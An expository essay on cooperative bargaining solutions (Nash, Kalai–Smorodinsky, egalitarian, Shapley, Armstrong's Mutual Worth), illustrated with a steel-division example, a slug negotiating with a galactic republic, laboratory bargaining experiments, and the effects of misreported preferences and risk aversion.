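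The result depends on the common measure, and neither party can be trusted to choose it. A party benefits from overstating its own gains if the aim is to maximize their sum, but from understating them if the aim is to equalize gains. Under equal gains, the lives side would benefit from saying that a life is worth only a paperclip, and the paperclip side from calling human life priceless. Coca-Cola, if it was the partner, had a similar incentive to say that money hardly mattered to it. Agreeing on a measure before dividing the steel wouldn't solve this, because every division that gives both parties something corresponds to exactly one value of k, so bargaining over k would amount to bargaining over the steel.

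Kalai's theorem doesn't settle this choice, because it assumes the measure has already been chosen. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the egalitarian idea to larger groups, in which players receive equal compensation for cooperating. The comparison between players still has to come from outside the theory.

Money is the most common candidate for a shared scale of utility. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) explains that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions assume that utilities measure willingness to pay and can therefore be compared between agents, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not.

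Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *Fair Online Bilateral Trade*, apply the idea of equal gains to a trading platform that proposes prices to buyers and sellers. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept $60, a price of $80 gives each a gain of $20. Maximizing the smaller gain can conflict with maximizing the total gain. In a version of their example, the buyer would always pay $100, while the seller's minimum is either zero or $90, with equal probability. A price of $90 allows every trade and produces an average total gain of $55, but the smaller of the two gains averages only $5. A price of $50 loses half the trades and lowers the average total to $50, but it raises the average smaller gain to $25. The platform might accept the lower total because, as Bachoc and colleagues note, very unequal gains can drive traders away.

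Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so a poor seller and a rich buyer who each gain $20 may not benefit equally. The partner made the same complaint about dividing the $5 million equally, but as the richer side. In the steel example, the paperclip agent may have no money and no use for any, so there may be no price with which to measure its gain.

### Chips worth different sums

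If money can stand in for utility, scale invariance predicts that two people bargaining over chips will divide them the same way whether each chip is worth the same amount of money to both players or twice as much to one of them.

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had 60 male undergraduates bargain in pairs across a table. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar with the added rule that one player could not receive more than 60 cents, and they all split it equally too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the player with the limit 37.5 cents, so this result favoured Nash's axiom of irrelevant alternatives.

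Each of the last ten pairs had 60 poker chips to divide, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. Scale invariance together with symmetry implies 30 chips each, or 60 cents for one player and 30 for the other. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents. Each pair therefore earned 80 cents in total, 10 cents less than if they had divided the chips equally. The rules did not allow one player to pay the other, and no one suggested it.

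Nalebuff cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer equal sacrifices, but the agreements show the reverse. Equal sacrifices of money would have given 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth 2 cents. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a later experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf supports equal gains.

Nydegger and Owen suggest that the students were trying to compare their utilities and used money to do so. Their experiment cannot establish this because its design equates cents with utility. If a student cared much less about the second 20 cents than about the first, raising the value of each chip might do more than rescale that student's utility.

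### Lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this difficulty by having players divide lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise received nothing. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, that share has an expected utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Winning a bigger prize can still be assigned a utility of 1, so a scale-invariant solution should divide the tickets in the same way regardless of the sizes of the prizes.

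The players exchanged typed messages at separate computer terminals and did not learn who their opponents were. In some games both prizes were $1. In others, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while in another eight pairs each player knew only their own. With the unequal prizes, the players' expected winnings would be equal if the one with the smaller prize got 75 per cent of the tickets and the other got 25 per cent, a lead of 50 percentage points.

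*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) compares these results with those of a new experiment, in which players at terminals divided 100 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents each to the other. The table shows how many more chips, or percentage points of tickets, went to the player with the less valuable chips or the smaller prize. Scale invariance and symmetry predict a difference of zero in every row.

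| Experiment | Pairs | Lead that equalises money | Average lead observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nydegger and Owen, chips, both values known | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Roth and Malouf (1979), tickets, both prizes known | 11 | 50 | 34.6 |
| Roth and Malouf (1979), tickets, only own prize known | 8 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Roth and Malouf (1982), chips, both values known | 12 | 50 | 35.4 |
| Roth and Malouf (1982), chips, only own value known | 12 | 50 | 0 |

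When players knew both values, they moved well away from an equal division of chips or tickets, but on average they stopped short of equal money. The students who bargained face to face all reached the same agreement, while the anonymous players' agreements varied a good deal. In the ticket game with unequal prizes and full information, the standard deviation of the lead was about 19 percentage points. Bargaining face to face may have made it harder to argue for an unequal result, though the studies also differed in other ways.

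When players knew only their own values, the ticket results fit scale invariance. They could also have arisen because players who could not compare prizes divided equally whatever they could both see. Roth and Malouf designed some of the chip games to separate these explanations. In these games, one chip for one player used up as much of the total as two chips for the other, so the first could have at most 75 chips and the second at most 150. Scale invariance implies that each player gets half their maximum, or 37.5 and 75 chips, a difference of 37.5. Players who knew only their own values mostly settled on about 50 chips each, and the average difference between the players ranged from 2 to 7 chips across versions.

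So scale invariance failed even when nobody could compare earnings. The players' agreements were closer to equal gains than to anything scale-invariant. They equalised money to some extent when the experimenters let them see it, and equalised chips otherwise.

In these experiments, either both players knew the other's value or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of what each player knew and whether that was common knowledge. The shift towards equal expected winnings depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize, who gains from pointing out the inequality, knew both prizes. This fits the view that bargainers argue from fairness when it helps them, although they may also sincerely believe the argument.

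Roth and Malouf also tested whether people would insist on equality even when it meant waste, as it does under the strict egalitarian solution with the 40-tonne mill. In one game, the first player could have up to a 60 per cent chance of winning and the second up to 30 per cent, and neither chance reduced the other. Equal gains would be 30 per cent each. Seventeen of 19 pairs chose 60 and 30, and only one chose equal chances. In a second game, the two chances could add up to at most 90 per cent, and the second player could have no more than 40. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, one chose 40 each, four reached other agreements and four failed to agree. Most of these players let the other have what they could not use themselves. The rule that best describes their choices makes the smaller gain as large as possible and then lets the other side take what is left, but it lacks the monotonicity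 that Kalai wanted.

### From agreements to justice

Later work has also failed to support scale invariance. In one experiment with free-form bargaining, a significant share of pairs divided money equally even when one player would have received more without a deal. This is hard to defend as a fair bargain, since the player who lost by agreeing had no reason to accept except the appeal of equal numbers. It suggests that people can be drawn to a simple division even when it is inconsistent with every major theory of bargaining.

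Habits of this kind may also depend on experience. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) describes an experiment in which different groups learned to use four different bargaining solutions, then kept playing to test whether these conventions lasted. If people can learn several conventions, the popularity of one is weak evidence that it is just. Nydegger and Owen similarly present their own results as a description of behaviour, and write that subjects who behave irrationally do not undermine a mathematical axiom.

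The experiments also differ from the cases that make scale troubling, because the players all wanted money and the sums were small. The players were students with no known difference in need, so equal earnings were a plausible stand-in for equal benefits. If one had been a millionaire, equal earnings would have meant unequal benefits, as they did for Nalebuff and his partner, and we can't tell from the results which kind of equality the students would have chosen. Surveys about needs and tastes address that question more directly.

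The parties to the steel deal have no shared currency and can both count only the steel, so their position is closest to that of the players who could see only chips. If they behaved like those players, they would probably take 50 tonnes each, which is also the Nash solution. But suppose the paperclip side could use only highly refined steel, and each refined tonne took two of the original 100 tonnes to make. The Nash solution would still divide the original steel equally, leaving the lives side with 50 tonnes and the paperclip side with 25 refined tonnes. If the parties instead equalised the usable steel they received, each would get 33.3 tonnes, and about 17 more people would die than under the Nash solution.

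## A slug and a galactic republic

In a thought experiment from Armstrong's *Gains from trade*, a slug meets the New Republic, a state that spans a galaxy and commands its fleets, armies and factories. The slug moves slowly around a single plant and may own one leaf, though it can't document its ownership. Both have preferences, and Armstrong asks how much each side's preferences should count when they make a deal.

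Armstrong had taken part in a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, that looked for a single way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. Of the methods it considered for putting utilities on a common scale, the one with the most good properties set each party's best attainable outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. He calls this method "a very silly one", and a small version of the slug case shows why. Suppose both sides want only leaves, and the republic has 1,000 while the slug has one. If each extra leaf matters a little less than the last, in the same way for both, the sum of their utilities is largest when each has 500.5 leaves, so the republic would have to give the slug about half of what it owns.

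Armstrong thinks this is absurd because the republic would never accept it, and because the republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals, so it makes no sense to give them the same weight as one slug's. The first reason is a prediction about how a powerful party would act, and doesn't settle whether the refusal would be just. The second is about fairness, but it would not apply if the republic were a single enormous creature.

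Much of the absurdity disappears once the rule takes account of what each side already has. Armstrong assumes a default in which both sides keep their own goods. If value is linear and the number of leaves is fixed, no transfer benefits both sides, so the Nash solution leaves the republic with 1,000 leaves and the slug with one. But the problem returns if they can produce something together. Suppose a greenhouse would grow 100 extra leaves only if both sides helped. The Nash solution would give each side 50 of them. Armstrong complains that this rule "has no concept of relative power". That is true of the new leaves, because the republic's wealth raises its disagreement point but doesn't affect how the two sides divide the gains.

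### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of Nash's axioms and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the Pareto frontier. In the steel example, the line runs from (0, 0) to 100 lives and 100 million paperclips and crosses the frontier at 50 lives and 50 million paperclips. Each side gets half of its ideal, as under the Nash solution. Counting paperclips in crates would shrink the ideal and the gain by the same factor, so the fraction would not change.

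The two solutions differ when one side's ideal is smaller. When the wire mill can handle only 70 tonnes, the ideal point is 100 lives and 70 million paperclips. The Nash solution is still 50 lives and 50 million paperclips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 58.8 lives and 41.2 million paperclips, because each side then gets 58.8 per cent of its ideal. The mill's limit rules out only deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway, so the change in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

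Defenders of that axiom can ask why the paperclip side should get almost nine million fewer paperclips when those deals are removed, since it was never going to get more than 70 million. If unchosen deals can affect the outcome, a party also has a reason to propose extravagant deals that nobody would sign, to raise its ideal. Critics answer that the extreme deals show how much each side concedes. If the steel is split equally, both sides give up half of their ideal with an unlimited mill. With the smaller mill, the same split still makes the lives side give up half, but the paperclip side gives up only 29 per cent.

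Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers to call the axiom "contraction independence", because the usual name presupposes that the missing alternatives are irrelevant. He notes that Nash himself expressed misgivings about it in 1953. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that a contraction can favour one party, which seems to call for a different outcome. Later theorists have proposed weaker versions that apply only when a change is balanced between the parties, for instance when it reduces both ideals in the same proportion, which the 70-tonne mill would not do.

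The axiom is more compelling for one person than for two. A person who can stay home alone, walk with a friend or go to a dinner party might choose the walk. If they switch to the party when staying home is no longer an option, they seem to be choosing inconsistently. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a forum post, explains this behaviour as a bargain between two parts of the person. If one part wants quiet and the other wants company, the option of staying home lets the quiet part hope for more, and the walk becomes a reasonable compromise. Whether or not people work this way, two bargainers have no shared ranking of deals to be consistent with, so an axiom of individual rationality needs a separate defence before it applies to them.

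Kalai and Smorodinsky's own argument concerns what happens when new deals become available. Suppose the lives side can return its steel after the rescue, and a furnace turns some of it into paperclips. With an old furnace, the parties can have 100 million paperclips and no rescues, 75 million paperclips and 75 rescues, no paperclips and 100 rescues, or a lottery among these. A better furnace then adds the option of 70 million paperclips and 100 rescues. The Nash solution moves from 75 million paperclips and 75 rescues to this new option. The paperclip side loses five million paperclips, even though the better furnace would let it have more than before alongside any given number of rescues.

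To prevent this, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. The axiom, as Kıbrıs (2008) states it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, is that enlarging the feasible set must not hurt a party as long as the other party's ideal stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom, and with the better furnace both sides go up from 75 to about 77.

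Together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, the new axiom leaves only one possible solution. With the better furnace, the frontier outcome that gives each side the same fraction of its ideal is 76.9 rescues and 76.9 million paperclips. The proof starts with a smaller problem that contains only this outcome, the two deals that give one side 100 and the other nothing, the absence of a deal, and all lotteries among these. If paperclips are counted in millions, as scale invariance allows, this problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select 76.9 for each side. The other deals are then put back, as in the proof for the egalitarian solution. They do not raise either side's ideal, so under the new axiom neither side may end up with less. Because 76.9 each is already on the frontier, the solution does not change.

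The new axiom also has drawbacks. In the furnace example, moving from the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the paperclip side about seven million more paperclips, but 23 fewer people survive. The axiom also protects a party only while the other's ideal stays the same. With a 40-tonne mill, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 71.4 lives and 28.6 million paperclips. If a full-sized mill opens, the solution becomes 50 lives and 50 million paperclips, so the better equipment leads to 21 more deaths. Under the Nash solution, the same change leads to only ten more deaths.

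Neither rule settles Armstrong's point about countless individuals, but they treat it differently. Suppose the republic negotiates over the greenhouse as 1,000 citizens, each of whom wants the republic as a whole to have as many leaves as possible. The Nash solution then maximises a product of 1,001 gains, 1,000 of them the republic's, and gives the republic 99.9 of the 100 new leaves. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives it 50, because every negotiator then gets half of its ideal gain. Someone who thinks the number of individuals should matter may prefer the Nash solution here, but that solution also gives a larger share to any party that can send more negotiators with the same goal.

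### Mutual Worth

Armstrong wanted a rule that reflects power directly. He argues that an agent in a trade is offering influence over its own decisions, so he wants agents who expect to meet again to maximise a sum of their utilities. His Mutual Worth solution bases the common scale for those utilities on how much each agent would gain by controlling the other. It works as follows when the republic has 1,000 leaves, the slug has one, and value is linear for both.

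1. Set each side's utility to zero at the default, where both keep what they have.

2. Set each side's utility to one at the outcome it would choose if it also made all of the other's decisions. The republic would take the slug's leaf, so one leaf is worth 1 to it. The slug would take the republic's 1,000 leaves, so one leaf is worth 0.001 to the slug.

3. Choose the outcome with the largest sum.

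| Outcome | Republic | Slug | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slug gives up its leaf | 1 | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The republic gives the slug one leaf | −1 | 0.001 | −0.999 |
| The republic gives the slug everything | −1,000 | 1 | −999 |

The slug loses its only leaf and gets nothing in return. The slug could keep its leaf only if losing it would be at least as bad for the slug as gaining all 1,000 of the republic's leaves would be good for it. One commenter doubted that evolution would produce such a slug, because the descendants that so many leaves could feed would matter far more to its fitness than its own survival.

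Armstrong accepts that a deal can leave one side worse off than no deal would. But on this scale nobody can lose more than they could have won, because the sum would then be negative and changing nothing would be better. The republic therefore risks at most a leaf. He also offers a version that allows only deals that leave neither side worse off. The slug would then keep its leaf, but the republic would still get all 100 of the greenhouse's new leaves, even though they could not grow without the slug.

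Armstrong notes that his solution, Mutual Worth, can use the same ideal points as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The usual Kalai–Smorodinsky solution counts only deals that leave the other side no worse off, but Kıbrıs mentions a variant that drops this restriction. Without it, the republic's ideal in the greenhouse case is a gain of 101 leaves and the slug's is a gain of 1,100. The variant gives both the same fraction of their ideals, so the slug would get about 92 of the 100 new leaves. Mutual Worth would give all 100 to the republic, along with the slug's own leaf. The slug has the higher ideal because it is poorer, and a higher ideal means a larger share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky variant but a smaller weight under Mutual Worth.

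### Why a slug might agree

Armstrong's case for Mutual Worth depends on uncertainty about future partners. An agent that doesn't know whom it will meet might be equally likely to face any given situation and the same situation with the roles reversed. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides a normalised gain of h, the agent can expect h. If Mutual Worth gives one side x and the other y, the agent can expect their average. Mutual Worth maximises x + y, so this average is never below h.

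A commenter objected that x and y are in different units, as counting in leaves shows. An agent that is equally likely to be the republic or the slug would have an expected score of about 0.5 under Mutual Worth, the average of 1 and −0.001. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution it would score zero, because no leaves would change hands. But under Mutual Worth the agent is as likely to gain a leaf as to lose one, so on average it gains no leaves. Mutual Worth appears better only because the same leaf counts a thousand times as much when the agent is rich. Another commenter compared the argument to the two-envelopes paradox, in which similar reasoning seems to show that one should always swap one sealed envelope for another.

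Armstrong replied that wealth alone doesn't determine which side a rule will favour. An agent that can make ten million kinds of goods might meet someone who wants only one of them and offers only one in return. The terms would then depend on how each side values those two goods. A strong agent could therefore find itself in almost any kind of bargain. He conceded that a proper defence would need probabilities for the partners and preferences an agent might encounter. Without them, the argument shows at most that some agents would benefit from adopting the rule in advance.

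Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised two other problems. In one example, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as much as Alice values hers, but he values anything beyond it only a ninth as much, and he has no use for more than 1.9 units. Complete control of Alice would therefore raise his utility by only 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utilities by ten. Beyond Bob's first unit, the resource then counts for 1.11 per unit if he gets it and 1 if Alice keeps it. Bob ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units because he had so little left to gain.

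Armstrong agreed with the calculation but blamed Bob's low ideal rather than diminishing value. He said Alice could benefit too if her utility rose sharply at the right place. For example, if 1.05 units would bring her utility to its maximum of 2, the rule would give her 1.05 and leave Bob with 0.95. So the rule does not always favour the party with modest wants, but the division it produces depends heavily on where each party stops wanting more.

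In Wei Dai's other example, both parties value leaves linearly and one starts with slightly more. If Alice has 101 leaves and Carol has 100, a leaf counts for 1/100 when it goes to Alice and 1/101 when it goes to Carol, so Alice gets all 201. If Carol had started with 102, she would have got everything. Another commenter added that Alice would therefore have to refuse some gifts. If she accepted ten leaves on condition that Carol got twelve, Carol would have 112 leaves to Alice's 111, and Alice would lose everything in the trade that followed. Someone replied that the default should be fixed before any such offer.

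Armstrong didn't dispute this result either, but he thought that equally linear value in every resource was rare. With other preferences, the poorer party can win. In his example, Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. Either would score 1 with all $2,100, but with nothing Alice would score −1 and Bob only −0.5. The sum of their scores is therefore largest, at 0.5, when Alice gets all the money. The example shows that the rule doesn't always favour the rich, but the rule still lets one party take everything from another that had no reason to agree. Armstrong accepted that an agent with a good idea of its likely partners might prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Most agents do have some idea, as a commenter pointed out, and if the rule were compulsory they could gain by changing their own preferences or by seeking out partners who would have to give them resources.

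### Division by contribution

Another way to account for inequality is to consider what each party adds to a joint venture. The Shapley value, a standard method in cooperative game theory, assigns each party the increase in total value when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Wei Dai illustrates this with a civilisation that needs somewhere to put its waste entropy, or disorder. Every useful activity produces entropy, and a black hole can absorb an amount that grows with the square of its mass. The owners of matter can therefore do more by building one black hole together than by building separate ones. If a black hole's value is the square of its mass in kilograms, and Alice has 3 kg and Bob has 2 kg, they could produce 9 and 4 alone, but 25 together. If Alice joins first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. If Bob joins first, he adds 4 and Alice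 adds 21. On average Alice adds 15 and Bob adds 10, so those are their shares.

With two parties, this is the same as Nalebuff's equal split of what an agreement adds. Alice and Bob produce 12 more together than separately, so each gets 6. In this example, the shares happen to be proportional to the masses.

Now suppose the republic brings 1,000 kg and the slug brings 1 kg. The table compares several divisions, assuming that value is linear and transferable between the two sides.

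| Division | Republic | Slug |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Equal halves of the total | 501,000.5 | 501,000.5 |
| Shapley value | 1,001,000 | 1,001 |
| Mutual Worth | 1,002,001 | 0 |
| Mutual Worth, with neither side worse off | 1,002,000 | 1 |

The Shapley value avoids both extremes. The republic gets a thousand times as much as the slug, in proportion to its mass, but they divide the extra 2,000 equally. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same result if the disagreement point is what each would get working alone. This division can therefore satisfy both someone who demands that rewards match contributions and someone who demands equal gains. The republic may still complain that it gains a tenth of a per cent while the slug becomes a thousand times richer. But the republic would lose 1,000 if the slug withdrew, and the slug would lose the same amount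 if the republic withdrew. The Shapley value always makes these two losses equal.

It also gives a partial answer to the point about countless individuals. If the republic is really 1,000 citizens with 1 kg each, the Shapley value gives the slug and each citizen 1,001, so the slug's share doesn't depend on whether the citizens count separately. This is because value grows with the square of the mass. If it grew with the cube, the slug would get about 1.5 million against a united republic but only about 1 million against separate citizens. Wei Dai saw a weakness in this, because parties could increase their joint share by transferring matter among themselves before the division. Dividing in proportion to mass would prevent that gain, but it works only when everyone contributes the same kind of thing.

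Several sets of axioms lead to the Shapley value. In one set, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, and a party's share in two combined ventures is the sum of its shares in each. Wei Dai found the last axiom the least obviously reasonable.

The method's notion of contribution may also disappoint someone who wants to reward effort. In the steel example, neither side can get any steel alone, so whoever joins second adds all 100 tonnes. Each side therefore gets 50, even if one does nearly all the digging. The method also needs a single total to divide. The tonnage of steel can serve as that total, but only because the calculation ignores what each side wants the steel for.

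### Lying about what one wants

Bargaining solutions depend on the parties' preferences, which the parties may misreport. If the paperclip side exaggerates all its utilities tenfold, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Mutual Worth solutions stay the same. But a party can gain by lying about which gambles it would accept. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country preparing to join the European Union, which negotiates with the Union over its tariff on European imports. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If the Union's utility is linear and the country's is the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution sets the tariff at 33 per cent. If the country pretends its utility is linear too, the tariff rises to 50 per cent.

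Under the Nash solution, each party does best by appearing as willing to take risks as possible, whatever the other party reports. When the parties are dividing a single good and everyone knows that both want more of it, these lies lead to an equal division. Each side gets 50 tonnes of steel, the same as if both had told the truth.

A party can do much more damage if it can also lie about which outcomes it prefers. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Armstrong shows that under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single deal that both sides truly prefer to the default, by claiming that every other deal would be worse for it than the default.

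Suppose the steel comes in ten bars of ten tonnes each, and the paperclip side claims that it needs exactly nine bars and that any other number would seriously harm it. The only deal that then appears to benefit both sides gives it nine bars and the lives side one. The lives side saves ten people instead of 50, and with smaller bars it might save only one. The result would still look fair by the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, because on the reported preferences both sides would get almost all they could hope for. Armstrong considers this especially bad for that solution, which gives up the largest total to be fair and then fails to protect the honest party.

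Under Mutual Worth, a liar can also get some deals that make the other side worse off. The slug could claim that 1.99 leaves would satisfy it completely and that losing its own leaf would be a catastrophe. If leaves are divisible, the republic would then have to give it 0.99 of a leaf, whereas an honest slug would have lost its own leaf. The slug could not get much more by lying, because the republic never loses more than it stood to gain.

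These lies require detailed knowledge of the other side, and Armstrong left open how much a party could gain with only a rough idea of its opponent's preferences. They also work only if the other side is honest. If the lives side also insisted on exactly nine bars, no deal would appear to benefit both sides, so neither would get any steel and all 100 people would die.

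## One side wants without limit, the other has diminishing returns

Even when both sides are honest, their shares can depend on how quickly each side's returns diminish. Treutlein illustrates this with an example adapted from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They live in separate universes and can't send each other anything, but each cares how the other uses their units.

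Alice's value is linear, so each unit of resource that either of them spends on her goals is worth 1 to her. Bob has diminishing returns within each universe. The resources needed to give him a little more utility there rise in proportion to the utility he already gets there, so giving him x units of utility takes x²/2 units of resource. Spending y units on him in one universe therefore gives him √(2y) units of utility.

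If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is wasteful because Bob's fifth unit adds only 0.33 to his utility, whereas the first unit Alice spent on him would add 1.41. If she spent one unit on him and he spent two on her, she would gain 1 and he would gain 0.7.

On the Pareto frontier, Alice and Bob each spend the same amount, s, on Bob's goals. If one spent more than the other, shifting some of that spending to the other universe would help Bob without making Alice worse off. Alice's utility is then 15 − 2s and Bob's is 2√(2s). With t = √(2s), their gains over no deal are 5 − t² and 2t − √10. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which requires 3t² − √10 t − 5 = 0, so t is about 1.92 and s about 1.85. Alice therefore spends 8.15 of her units on her own goals, and Bob spends 3.15 of his on hers. Her utility rises from 10 to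 11.3, and his from 3.16 to 3.84.

Bob's goals now receive 3.7 units in total instead of 5, but he is better off because the spending is spread over two universes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is almost the same and gives each side about 52 per cent of its largest possible gain.

Treutlein also proves that, when the frontiers are smooth, the parties can avoid waste only if they all trade off one another's goals at the same rate. Here, both should put resources into Bob's goal until another unit of his utility would take 1.92 units of resource. If Alice stopped before that point and Bob went past it, both could gain by moving towards each other's rate.

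The deal works only because Bob's value diminishes separately in each universe. If he cared about the total spent on him across all universes, Alice would lose the same amount for every unit that helped him, and no deal could benefit both. Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) makes a similar distinction. An agent that wants as much of something as possible is easy to trade with, since a partner can make more of it. An agent that cares about an average is almost impossible to trade with, because extra copies may even make things worse. Agents with diminishing returns fall in between. For example, an agent that counts only unique human lives would discount identical copies its partners happened to create.

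### Steel and satisfaction

The steel example has only one pool of steel, so diminishing returns change how the parties divide it. Suppose the lives side's value grows as the square root of its steel, as the paperclip agent's did in an earlier variation.

At the Nash solution, a small transfer of steel changes both sides' gains by the same percentage. If the lives side has x tonnes, one more tonne increases its steel by a fraction 1/x but its gain by about half as much, 1/(2x). Giving up that tonne reduces the other side's gain by a fraction 1/(100 − x). The two changes in gain are equal when 2x = 100 − x, so the lives side gets 33.3 tonnes.

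The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction f of its maximum value. To reach that fraction, the paperclip side needs a fraction f of the steel, but the lives side needs only f². All the steel is used when f² + f = 1, so f is about 0.618 and the lives side gets 38.2 tonnes.

Now suppose the lives side values steel linearly up to one tonne and has no use for more. Below one tonne, the product x(100 − x) rises with x. Above one tonne, the lives side gains nothing while the other side loses, so the Nash solution is one tonne. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x = (100 − x)/100, so x is 100/101, or about 0.99 tonnes.

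| Lives side's value | Solution | Steel for the lives side | Lives side's share of its maximum value | Paperclip side's share of its maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Both | 50 tonnes | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | Nash | 33.3 tonnes | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Square root | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2 tonnes | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Stops at one tonne | Nash | 1 tonne | 100% | 99% |
| Stops at one tonne | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.99 tonnes | 99% | 99% |

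A side can thus be largely satisfied with a small share of the steel. If only one person were in danger, the lives side would have no reason to complain about getting one tonne. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is harder to defend here, because it gives that person a 1 per cent chance of dying to give the other side 9,900 more paperclips. But the figures would be the same if 100 people were in danger and their negotiator lost interest after the first rescue. One tonne would then fully satisfy the negotiator while 99 people died.

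### Is caution a fair reason for a smaller share?

Roth in 1979, and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981, proved that the square root case follows a general pattern. When two parties bargain over riskless outcomes and one becomes more risk-averse without changing how it ranks them, the Nash solution never hurts the opponent and usually helps it. Greater risk aversion makes a party's utility function more concave, so an extra tonne raises its gain by a smaller percentage. If the lives side's value grew as the tenth root of its steel, it would get only 9.1 tonnes. The theorem also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but that would leave the lives side with 16.5 tonnes.

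One defence of this result compares the deal with tossing a coin for all the steel. The lives side, with its square-root utility, would accept as little as 25 tonnes for certain instead of the toss, while the paperclip side would want at least 50. Agreeing on a split therefore leaves another 25 tonnes to divide. An equal split of the steel would give all 25 to the lives side, and the paperclip side would do no better than with the coin. The Nash solution gives 8.3 of the 25 tonnes to the lives side and 16.7 to the paperclip side, so the lives side still does better than with the coin, and the paperclip side gains from sparing it the risk.

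This defence is less convincing once we consider why the lives side is cautious. If later tonnes would only treat milder illnesses, it makes sense to give that side less steel. But if every tonne would save a life and the negotiator merely dislikes gambling, the utility function is the same, and about 17 more people die than under an equal split. Nash's theory treats these cases alike because it measures value by choices among gambles. Poor people are also often more cautious with a given sum because they can't afford to lose it, so the rule may give less money to whoever needs it more.

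The economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice separates diminishing returns from dislike of risk. In this theory, an agent can value every tonne equally and still dislike gambles, because it gives extra weight to the chance of a bad result. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) uses this theory to re-examine the disadvantage of caution in bargaining. In some theories that give up expected utility, a party can even lose when its opponent becomes more cautious.

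Caution can also be an advantage within Nash's own theory. Roth and Rothblum's *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982) studies agreements that may leave a party worse off than no agreement would. Suppose the lives side has 25 tonnes and must stake them on a joint mine, which has an even chance of producing 200 tonnes and otherwise destroys the stake. To accept the gamble, the lives side would need at least 50 tonnes from a successful mine if it valued tonnes linearly, or 100 if it valued them by their square root. The Nash solution gives it 125 tonnes from a successful mine in the linear case and about 148 in the square-root case. As Roth and Rothblum explain, the more cautious party needs better terms before it will accept the risk.

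The effect of risk aversion can also depend on the bargaining procedure. In a strategic model by Martin Osborne, two parties hold out against each other, each unsure of the other's preferences. If one becomes more risk-averse, the other may end up worse off, and a party may want to appear more cautious than it is. Bold negotiators therefore don't necessarily do better. The theorem applies to certain formal solutions to riskless problems, and it doesn't establish whether the bolder side deserves more.

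### When there is much more to share

Diminishing value can also make agreement easier. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that parties will have less reason to fight over shares if they expect AI to expand their total resources enormously. He calls the outcomes that almost everyone would then prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after Pareto. He illustrates this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same.

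Suppose two parties each start with half of the total. If the total grows by 50 per cent, a party that takes 90 per cent of it ends up with 2.7 times what it had, compared with 1.5 times under an equal split. If the total grows a thousandfold, the figures are 1,800 and 1,000. Suppose also that demanding 90 per cent risks a breakdown in which both parties keep only what they started with. The table shows the highest risk of breakdown at which the demand would still be worth making if the alternative is a guaranteed equal split.

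| Growth of the total | Acceptable risk with logarithmic value | Acceptable risk with linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 59% | 71% |
| Thousandfold | 7.8% | 44% |

If a party values resources logarithmically, the thousandfold expansion makes demanding more than an equal share a much worse gamble, because an equal share already secures most of what the party could gain. The acceptable risk would be even lower if a breakdown in bargaining led to war and destroyed existing resources.

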